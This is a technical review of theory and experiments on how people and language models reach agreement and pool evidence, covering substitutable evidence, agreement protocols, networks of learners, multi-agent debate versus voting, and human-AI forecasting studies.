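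Kong and Schoenebeck call evidence substitutable if the parties' pieces are independent given the outcome, as the errors of the two tests are. Suppose n parties talk until no single party's private evidence would add more than ε bits of information about the outcome to what the conversation has revealed. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that all the private evidence together would then add at most nε bits, because pieces that are independent in this way never add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. Conversation preserves the independence because each message depends only on the speaker's own evidence and on earlier messages.

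This guarantee is proportional to ε instead of its cube root. With two parties and ε = 0.01, at most 0.02 bits remain, so by a standard inequality the pooled estimate is typically within about 0.08 of Charlie's. The theorem is mainly useful for coarser messages, such as "high" and "low", because under this condition parties who announce exact probabilities agree completely after each has spoken once.

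Evidence can meet either definition of substitutes without meeting the other. If Alice and Bob have both seen the same X-ray, their evidence satisfies the rectangle condition, because neither can learn anything from the other, but it isn't independent given the outcome. With rare events, evidence can be independent given the outcome and still fail the rectangle condition. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and two tests with independent errors are each right 90 percent of the time. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 to 8 percent, and a second raises it to 45 percent. On average, the second test reduces squared error by more than four times as much as the first. Measured in bits, it provides slightly less information than the first, 0.022 against 0.025. The same evidence can be complements under one measure of error and substitutes under another. Frongillo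 and his coauthors extend their theorem to a family of measures that includes one based on bits, so it covers the two tests if the parties also use that measure for agreement and accuracy.

In a prediction market, false consensus appears as a price that nobody wants to change. In Kong and Schoenebeck's version, the price is a probability. Once the outcome is known, a trader who changed the price receives the logarithm of the probability that the new price gave to that outcome, minus the same logarithm for the old price. They prove that the expected payment for moving the price to one's honest estimate equals the mutual information of the evidence one reveals. In a market on the two coins, the price is 1/2 and neither trader expects to earn anything by trading, although someone who knew both coins would earn a full bit. Traders with substitutes do best by revealing what they know early, while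 it is still worth something, and traders with complements do best by waiting until others have revealed theirs. Frongillo and his coauthors point out that Michael Ostrovsky found a condition in 2012 under which a settled price reflects all the traders' information.

### Matching the best joint rule

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues aim for the middle standard. They require the final predictions to be about as accurate as the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both parties' evidence. They do not assume that the evidence is substitutable.

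Conversation calibration is too weak for this, because a calibrated party can ignore its own evidence. In the earlier example, the doctor replied 0.7 on ten days, and seven of those patients had fractures. If five of the patients were in severe pain and all five had fractures, she could have predicted 1 for them and 0.4 for the rest, lowering her total squared error from 2.1 to 1.2. The stronger condition, no conversation swap regret, prevents this. In each group of days with the same last message and the same reply, the reply must be at least as accurate as every rule in the party's class, applied to that party's evidence. Converse, the earlier algorithm, doesn't achieve this, but Collina and colleagues show how to turn any standard online learning algorithm into one that does.

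They also need a weak-learning assumption about the classes of rules. For every distribution of cases, whenever some joint rule beats the best constant prediction by γ, some rule that uses only Alice's evidence, or only Bob's, must beat that constant prediction by at least w(γ). The amount w(γ) must be positive but may be far smaller than γ.

Linear rules of bounded size satisfy this condition. A joint linear rule is the sum of a part that depends on Alice's evidence and a part that depends on Bob's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too, and that party can improve on a constant prediction by using a scaled-down version of its part. If neither part exceeds C in size, this gives w(γ) = γ²/(16C²). With C = 1, if the joint rule improves on a constant prediction by 0.1, this guarantees that one party can improve on it by at least 0.0006 alone.

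Together, the two conditions imply that no joint rule is more accurate overall than the predictions the parties agree on. Across all the days on which both parties end up at 0.7, neither can beat that prediction with a rule that uses its own evidence. If a joint rule could beat it, then by weak learning one of the parties could too, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other prediction. In practice, the parties agree only approximately, and they may do so in different rounds on different days. Collina and colleagues therefore have them talk for a fixed number of rounds every day, prove that the predictions nearly coincide in at least one round, and show that later rounds hardly increase the error.

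A simplified version of one of their examples shows why the parties have to reply to each other instead of combining their first estimates. A coin is tossed twice. Alice sees the first toss, Bob is told only the total number of heads, and they want the probability that the second toss was heads. Alice says 1/2. Bob says 0, 1/2 or 1 for a total of zero, one or two heads. Half the time both say 1/2, and no way of combining those two numbers gives the answer. But when Alice hears Bob say 1/2, she knows that the second toss was the opposite of hers. Her toss was uninformative on its own but determines the answer once Bob has spoken, so this evidence is not substitutable, yet the conversation still aggregates it. The best joint rule is linear, since it subtracts Alice's toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) from Bob's total.

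Weak learning fails for the two private coins if the joint class includes the rule "1 if the coins differ, 0 if they match". That rule is always right, but no rule based on one coin beats the constant 1/2. It can also fail for linear rules if there is no limit on their size. Suppose Alice's reading is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Bob's reading is hers plus 0.05 if the outcome is +1, and hers minus 0.05 if it is −1. Subtracting her reading from his and multiplying by 20 gives the outcome exactly, but Bob's best linear rule removes only about 1 percent of the squared error, and Alice's removes nothing. If the 0.05 were ten times smaller, Bob's rule would remove only a hundredth of a percent. (With a nonlinear rule, Bob could read off the outcome by himself, since +0.55 and −0.45 always mean +1. The failure therefore depends on the class of rules as well as on the evidence.)

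Collina and colleagues prove that their method needs the weak learning condition. Whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which a joint rule would improve on the agreed predictions but neither party can do so alone.

Collina and colleagues' bounds on the length of the conversation are loose. If two Bayesians exchange K messages, their final mean squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most the order of C/K^(1/6). Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 with C = 1 takes a million messages, and halving that excess takes 64 times as many. If the parties instead learn from a sample of past cases, the bound for the same 0.1 excess allows about 370 million rounds. However, the Bayesian result holds for every common prior, and they know of no earlier result on information aggregation that does.

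Bedaywi and colleagues use a similar weak-learning condition for Bayesians who tell each other only which action they think best. Suppose that whenever the expected utility is g below the maximum, one party can use its own evidence to raise it by w(g). The parties then come within γ of the maximum after at most (1 − γ)/w(γ) steps, rounded up. For example, if one party can always close half the remaining gap, they come within 0.1 of the maximum after at most 18 steps.

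### Chains and networks of learners

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) replaces the conversation with a network in which each learner sends its predictions once. A learner receives some features of each case and the predictions of the learners that feed into it. It fits the best linear formula to these inputs and passes on only its prediction.

In their opening example, x₁ and the outcome y are independent, and x₂ = y − x₁. The first learner sees only x₁, which alone doesn't help predict y, so it always predicts 0. The second sees x₂, and its best prediction is x₂/2, which leaves half of the squared error. Together, the two learners have seen enough to calculate y. A third learner that sees x₁ and the second learner's prediction can double that prediction and add x₁ to get y exactly.

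The depth D, the number of learners on the longest path, therefore matters most. Kearns and colleagues prove that if any M consecutive learners on a path together see all the features, the last learner's mean squared error exceeds that of the best linear formula by at most an amount on the order of M/√D. Width can't make up for a lack of depth. If one learner collects predictions from any number of others that each see a single feature, its error can be at least 1/3 even when the features together determine the outcome exactly.

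Their proof also gives a much better bound for two Bayesians than C/K^(1/6). Suppose Alice announces a and Bob replies b. Her remaining error, y − a, is uncorrelated with anything she could calculate from her own evidence, and the same is true of Bob's error, y − b, and his evidence. If the root-mean-square gap between a and b is g, then the average product of Bob's error and any rule of Alice's of size at most C is at most gC. So no sum of such a rule and a rule of Bob's can have a mean squared error more than 2gC below Bob's. Each reply lowers the mean squared error by exactly the mean squared gap, and the error starts at 1/4 or less, so in a conversation of K messages some gap g is at most 1/(2√(K − 1)). The error never rises afterwards, so the final excess is at most C/√(K − 1). With C = 1, 101 messages are enough for an excess of 0.1, compared with a million under the C/K^(1/6) bound.

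The same argument covers nonlinear rules if the joint rule adds a number that depends only on Alice's evidence to one that depends only on Bob's, and neither number is too large. Alice and Bob can agree and still miss evidence that is informative only in combination, as with the two private coins, or that can be used only by adding large numbers that cancel out.

Several later papers extend the work on networks. In *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026), the learners predict yes-or-no outcomes and pass on log-odds, and the excess is again at most on the order of M/√D. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) improves the bound for a path to M²/D, which is the best possible. In the worst case, the error may barely fall until D is on the order of M². If there are ten features and each learner sees one, the original bound requires a path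 of 10,000 learners to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1, while the new bound requires 1,000, ignoring constants.

*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) lets a designer choose the network. Each learner sees one of d features, and the designer may or may not know the distribution of cases. For three or more features, the table shows the depth needed for the last learner to match the best linear formula exactly.

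| Predictions each learner may receive | Designer knows the distribution | Designer doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No depth is enough; the excess shrinks as 1/D | No depth is enough |
| 2 | On the order of d | On the order of d log d |
| 3 or more | d | On the order of d log d |

Bateni and colleagues use an example with three features to show that one earlier prediction per learner isn't enough. The features are nearly identical because they share a large random component, and the small differences between them determine the outcome. A learner with one feature and one earlier prediction can cancel only a little of the shared component at a time, so each step leaves most of the error. With two earlier predictions per learner, a network of on the order of d² learners is exact for every distribution. A conversation between two people is a single path, so these results suggest that a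 few well-chosen links between several parties can achieve more than a longer exchange between two.

### Models that agree without talking

Two models can also agree because they were trained in similar ways. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) concerns models trained on independent samples with no coordination, and measures disagreement by the mean squared difference between their predictions. The paper contains bounds for four common training methods, under which disagreement falls to zero as a parameter of the method grows:

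- the number of models combined, for stacking
- the number of iterations, for gradient boosting
- the size of the network, for neural networks whose architecture is part of the optimisation
- the depth of the tree, for regression trees.

The analysis compares both models with their average. If one model's mean squared error exceeds that of the average by a, and the other's exceeds it by b, the mean squared difference between the two models is always 2(a + b). So if averaging would lower neither model's error by more than 0.001, their mean squared difference is at most 0.004.

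This reasoning derives agreement from accuracy. If both models are nearly as good as anything their training method could produce, they must be close to each other. The converse is false, because two models that both lack an important feature can agree almost perfectly and make the same mistakes. Agreement between such models is evidence that the training was stable, but it doesn't add any information that either model lacked.

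### How often real evidence is substitutable

Frongillo and his coauthors describe their condition as quite strong, since it must hold for every S and T. It is plausible when the parties have separate measurements of the same thing, such as two radiologists' readings of one fracture or two polls of one election. It is less plausible when one party knows how to interpret what the other has measured. For example, the risk of side effects may be hard to predict from a drug's dose without the patient's weight, as may an election result from a poll without knowledge of the pollster's usual bias.

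People often consult each other because their expertise differs, which probably makes complements more common in the conversations that matter most. For example, pain when the doctor presses on the wrist may mean one thing in a patient with brittle bones and another in a patient with old injuries, and only the predictive model has the records. But complements don't always lead to false consensus. If the doctor's estimate changes noticeably with the pain, her announcement carries information about it, and a model that has learned how pain and bone density interact can use both. The risk of false consensus is greatest when evidence hardly changes the estimate of whoever holds it.

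Kearns and colleagues ran chains and trees of learners on two real datasets and found that their error quickly approached that of the best linear model as depth increased. Features that cancel as precisely as those in the worst-case examples may therefore be uncommon. But the comparison was with a linear model, so the experiments don't measure how much accuracy the learners lost by missing combinations that no linear formula captures.

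One can check part of the condition for a particular pair of parties by taking a sample of cases for which both parties' evidence is on record, then fitting one model to each party's evidence and a third to both. For example, if a constant prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25, Alice's model 0.20 and Bob's 0.19, the separate improvements add up to 0.11. If the joint model has an error of 0.15, it improves on the constant by 0.10, which is less than the sum, so the evidence is substitutable overall. If its error is 0.10, the improvement is 0.15, which is more than the sum, so the evidence is partly complementary. The check doesn't cover what remains after several rounds of conversation, and it works only if someone can write down both kinds of evidence, which is hardest in the case of the doctor and the model.

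## Whether people and language models meet the conditions

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* is a theoretical paper with no experiments. Collina and colleagues can guarantee that a model is approximately conversation-calibrated by correcting its predictions with their algorithm, Converse. But they have to assume that the person meets this condition, and so does any language model that talks without such a correction.

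The theory makes three testable predictions: each party's revised forecast is right on average given the other's last message, the two forecasts come close to each other within a few rounds, and the error falls from round to round. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on calibration and accuracy, but almost none on how quickly the forecasts converge, because most of them fix the number of rounds in advance.

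### Language models in a maze

Only Shi and colleagues seem to have measured conversation calibration directly. They used a task that Davidson and coauthors devised in 2025, in which two agents have maps of the same 6-by-6 maze, but each map hides a different half of the cells. Before each move, the agents exchange four messages and then take the step the last speaker prefers. One wrong step ends the attempt. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, ten times each.

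In one version the agents told each other only their preferred step, and in another they stated a probability for each of the four directions. Stating probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini a little but didn't help the other three models. Shi and colleagues then used 100 other mazes to train a small neural network that corrects each forecast based on the forecast itself and the partner's last message. With the correction, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds, and their measured conversation-calibration error fell significantly.

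A small improvement at each step is enough to produce the doubling, because the probabilities of choosing correctly multiply along the path. An agent that chooses correctly 80 percent of the time finishes a ten-step maze about 11 percent of the time. At 86 percent, it finishes about 22 percent of the time.

Some of the gain also has little to do with conversation. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct step is down or right 97 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaces any forecast favouring up or left with 50 percent for down and 50 percent for right. This rule worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds.

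The fall in calibration error is weak evidence by itself for the same reason. An agent that always assigned 50 percent each to down and right would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless to its partner. The measurement is also rough, because each run contains only about 320 steps and the researchers sort them by eight probabilities, four from the speaker and four from the partner. Many of the groups probably contain only a few steps, and small groups look miscalibrated by chance.

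A more controlled experiment supports conditioning on the partner's message. Shi and colleagues trained small transformers on the mazes from scratch. Their success rose over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged recommendations. The researchers then distorted the probabilities in two ways that are common in language models, overconfidence and a pull towards the previous speaker:

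reported forecast = 1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2),

where p is the speaker's real forecast, q is the previous message, c measures overconfidence and λ measures the pull. Suppose Alice says 0.7, and Bob's evidence lowers his own forecast to 0.6. With c = 1 and λ = 0.6, he reports 0.72. If Alice takes this at face value, she concludes that his evidence supports hers, when in fact it points the other way. Somebody who knows both messages and the size of the pull can subtract 0.12 and recover the 0.6.

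With both distortions present, success fell from round to round. A correction based on both messages restored nearly all of the lost performance. A correction based only on the speaker's own forecast recovered much of the performance lost to overconfidence alone, but its small errors built up over the conversation. These results show that conversation calibration repairs the two biases when they are present, but because the researchers added the biases by hand, the results don't show how strong they are in ordinary language models.

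Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send their full responses instead of probabilities. Extra information can't hurt a Bayesian, but both models then solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85 percent when it has the whole map. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models that their moves were timed and they should hurry. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that language models can always fall back on a full exchange of evidence.

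### Three models and 202 questions

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether language models forecast real events more accurately after reading other forecasts. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Models in groups of three first made independent forecasts. Each then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own once. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one model. In half of the conditions all three models had the same background information, and in the other half each had a different part of it.

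The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

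Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. It is also small, since a fall from 0.501 to 0.481 means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 0.61 to 0.62.

If the gain is real, it didn't come from pooling evidence, since these models already had the same information. Bayesians with a common prior and the same evidence would have agreed from the start. The models must have differed in their priors or in how well they reasoned, which are the sources of disagreement in Hanson's theorem. The experiment could not test whether models pool evidence, because the background information didn't measurably improve the models' forecasts even before they saw each other's forecasts.

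Schneider and Schramm plotted calibration before and after the exchange and found no clear difference. They grouped the forecasts only by value, which tests ordinary calibration. Their data are public, so anyone could also check whether the revised forecasts were right on average given the other models' forecasts. Sorting each forecast into one of three levels would divide the 202 questions into nine groups of about 22, enough to reveal only large biases.

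A model that ignores an informative forecast from its partner can't be conversation-calibrated, because its errors will depend on what that forecast was. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) scored models on the direction in which their forecasts moved after they read news. In one variant, the prompt also contained human forecasters' current average forecast, and this made no measurable difference. However, the scores didn't measure how far off the revised probabilities were.

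### Why debate can fail where conversation helps

Most research on conversations between language models concerns multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and a vote usually decides the outcome. Du and coauthors popularized the method with a 2024 paper that reported gains in factual accuracy and reasoning. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li asked how much of the gain comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions, formal logic and common sense. These are the average accuracies for the version in which every agent reads all the others' answers.

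| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For both models, voting without debate was best on average, and longer debates were worse than shorter ones. For Qwen, the advantage of voting came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 percent of the time and a two-round debate 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2 percent and the two-round debate 73.4 percent. For Llama, voting was still better by about 2.5 percentage points when arithmetic was excluded.

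Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of debate. Each agent has a number of points for every possible answer and picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to that answer's points. It then adds one point for each answer it sees, including its own. Suppose there are two possible answers and all five agents start with three points for the right one and two for the wrong one. Each agent then has a 60 percent chance of being right. If four of them give the right answer, every agent ends the round with seven points for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and its chance of being right rises to 70 percent. If only two do, the chance falls to 50 percent. On average it stays at 60 percent, however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the estimates in Aaronson's random walk have the same property.

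Debate leaves accuracy unchanged, unlike the exchanges in the agreement theorems, where every reply improves it, because the agents in the debate model have no private evidence. They have all read the same question, and a peer's answer is a random draw from beliefs like their own. It gives them no new information about the truth, but they count it as evidence anyway.

When Bayesians have different evidence, the probability they give to the truth does rise on average. In the earlier example of two medical tests that are each right 80 percent of the time, someone who knows one result gives the truth an average probability of 0.68, which rises to 0.76 after they hear the other result.

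*Debate or Vote* therefore tests whether repeated exchange helps parties who start with the same information. It doesn't test conversation calibration, since the agents exchange answers with reasoning instead of probabilities, or information aggregation, since they have no separate information to combine. The theoretical model leaves out the possibility that the agents' reasoning exposes mistakes. This could have helped, but the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round in the experiments.

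The main results come from two small models, but a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen showed the same pattern on two benchmarks. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, produced a small gain on medical questions, where a two-round debate reached 84.2 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for a vote.

Choi and colleagues also changed the rules of debate to make agents more likely to keep right answers. When an agent that had once answered correctly kept that answer, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 percent. Applying that rule requires the answer key. Practical substitutes, in which agents tend to keep or copy the majority's answer, reached at most 76.3 percent, slightly below a plain vote.

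*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) offers a more realistic way to make debate useful. It proves that if agents give more weight to confident answers, and confidence is positively correlated with being right, the expected probability of the right answer rises. In the example with five agents, suppose three give the right answer with confidence 0.9 and two give the wrong one with confidence 0.6. Weighted by confidence, the points become 5.7 against 3.2, so the probability of the right answer rises to 64 percent instead of staying at 60. Much like the agreement protocols, this kind of debate depends on stated probabilities being informative. In the maze experiments, raw stated probabilities often weren't informative enough to help.

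Agreement between copies of one model is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, describes the application of Aumann's theorem to debate between language models as "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". It also includes a standard formula for how much a panel's vote is worth when its members make correlated errors. If n agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

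n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 2. This fits Schneider and Schramm's finding that copies of one model gained nothing from reading each other's forecasts.

### Updating or conforming

When a language model changes its answer after reading its peers' answers, it may be learning from them or only going along with them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes an experiment designed to tell these apart. Each of six models initially preferred one of two options while all its peers preferred the other, and the researchers counted how often in 120 repetitions the model voted with its peers.

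Four of the six models conformed more when the votes carried names than when they were anonymous. A name is no evidence about which option is better, so a Bayesian would have no reason to react to it. Five of the six also conformed more, as a Bayesian would, when the prompt stated that the peers had additional information. Most of the models therefore seem to respond to both evidence and social pressure. The experiment doesn't measure whether they moved by the right amount, because no outcome showed which option was correct.

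A simple instruction can't fix this. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) examines models whose peers unanimously give either a wrong answer or a right one. A model told to trust its own answer more resists wrong peers but also rejects right ones, because it has only the two answers themselves to judge by. Asking the model to reason through the question before answering helps because it can then check the peers' answer against its own derivation, which is something like private evidence in the agreement theorems.

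### People who talk to a model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions outside their expertise. The participants stated probabilities before and after an open conversation with GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Afterwards they were right on 71 percent of the questions, while GPT-4 alone was right on 75 percent, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

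People who first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers did better on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the internet. They became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

These results suggest that people can't reliably tell when a model is wrong. A conversation-calibrated person would on average have been at least as accurate as the last forecast they had heard. But GPT-4 made arguments in ordinary language instead of announcing probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test the condition directly.

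Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. Those who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right. People probably talk for longer about questions they find hard, so this may not be evidence against the prediction that longer conversations are more accurate. The theorem compares forecasts in successive rounds on the same cases, so cases with long conversations can still end with a larger error than cases the parties settled at once.

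An experiment in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) was closer in structure to the protocols. Fifty people each played 20 rounds of a counting game with an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A participant looked at a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many triangles, for example, it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. The assistant analysed a noisy version of the picture and replied with a list of possible counts. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second and revised the range. The assistant replied once more, and the participant gave a final range.

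The assistant's lists strongly affected people's answers. In one version of the game, people whose range had contained the right number dropped it in 5.1 percent of cases when the assistant's list included it, and in 35.3 percent when the list left it out. In another version, people who had missed the right number recovered it in 35.8 percent of cases when it was on the list, and in 6.4 percent when it wasn't.

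Part of this difference may come from the pictures, since a picture that is hard for the assistant probably also leaves a person less sure of their guess. But the researchers also randomly assigned people to assistants with different target error rates. People abandoned right answers more often with the assistant that could leave them out more often. This is better evidence that the omissions caused some of the losses.

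The game shows that people revise their answers over several rounds in response to a model's output, and that these revisions can introduce errors as well as correct them. It doesn't show whether people revise by the right amount, because neither the ranges nor the lists came with probabilities. Neither experiment isolates how much weight people give to a model's stated confidence.

### What remains if only the model is calibrated

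If the model runs Converse and the person follows no rule, each of the model's replies is still, on average, about as accurate as the person's last message or better. But a reply can be less accurate than the model's opening forecast, as with the doctor who answered 0.5 to everything. Converse could avoid this by grouping the days by the model's opening forecast as well as by the person's last message. The model's replies would then be at least as accurate as both. With ten levels for each forecast, this takes 100 groups per round instead of ten, and so roughly ten times as many days. Shi and colleagues' correction similarly uses the model's own forecast together with the partner's message.

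This change protects accuracy but doesn't guarantee agreement, which depends on the person whatever algorithm the model uses. With the doctor who always answers 0.5, the model would now keep repeating its accurate forecasts of 0 and 1, and the two would never agree.

Noorani and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up agreement as a goal. They object that agreement protocols treat the person and the AI system as equals, although the person is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the system, how far to trust it and when to stop. Their algorithm instead controls how often the assistant's list leaves out the right answer when the person already had it, and how often it does so when the person had missed it. After each case, it makes the lists more inclusive if such an error occurred and slightly less inclusive if not. After T cases, the rate of each error is at most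 its target plus

(1 + η)/(ηT),

where η is the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the excess is at most 1.1 percentage points, whatever the person does.

By comparison, the guarantee of fast agreement at ordinary precision needs about a billion days, ignoring constant factors. The weaker guarantee, however, doesn't limit the length of the lists, so an assistant could avoid leaving out the right answer by listing every possible one. It also doesn't cover the person's final decision.

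### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have measured conversation calibration in people. The counting game could do so with only a few changes. The question could be whether a picture contains more than 20 triangles, and the person and the model could take turns stating a probability until their probabilities were within 0.1 of each other or they had exchanged ten messages. They would learn the answer before the next picture.

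One group of participants should talk to a model with corrected forecasts and another to the same model without the correction. A third should revise their forecasts equally often without hearing from any model, because people may improve just by thinking or looking again. The researchers could group the participants' replies by value and by the model's last forecast, and compare each group with the actual outcomes. They could also record how many messages the parties needed and how the squared error changed from round to round on the same pictures.

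The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. To detect a bias of 0.05 in one group of replies, the researchers would need about 400 replies in that group. With five levels for the person's forecast and five for the model's, there are 25 groups, so they would need at least 10,000 pictures. At 20 pictures each, that takes 500 people, ten times as many as Noorani and colleagues recruited. Pooling people could also hide errors that cancel out, for example if half of them trusted the model too much and the other half too little. Testing a single doctor who saw 20 suitable patients a day would take 500 working days.

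Patience is less of an obstacle on average than in the worst case. With perfect calibration and ε = 0.1, a conversation takes at most 28 rounds on average, so the person sends at most about 14 messages. At ten seconds each, these take a little over two minutes, which seems acceptable for a medical decision but not for a trivial one. The 2,000 rounds that the theorem allows for ε = δ = 0.1 would take the person nearly three hours. Most people would give up long before that, so their last forecast would reflect fatigue as well as evidence.
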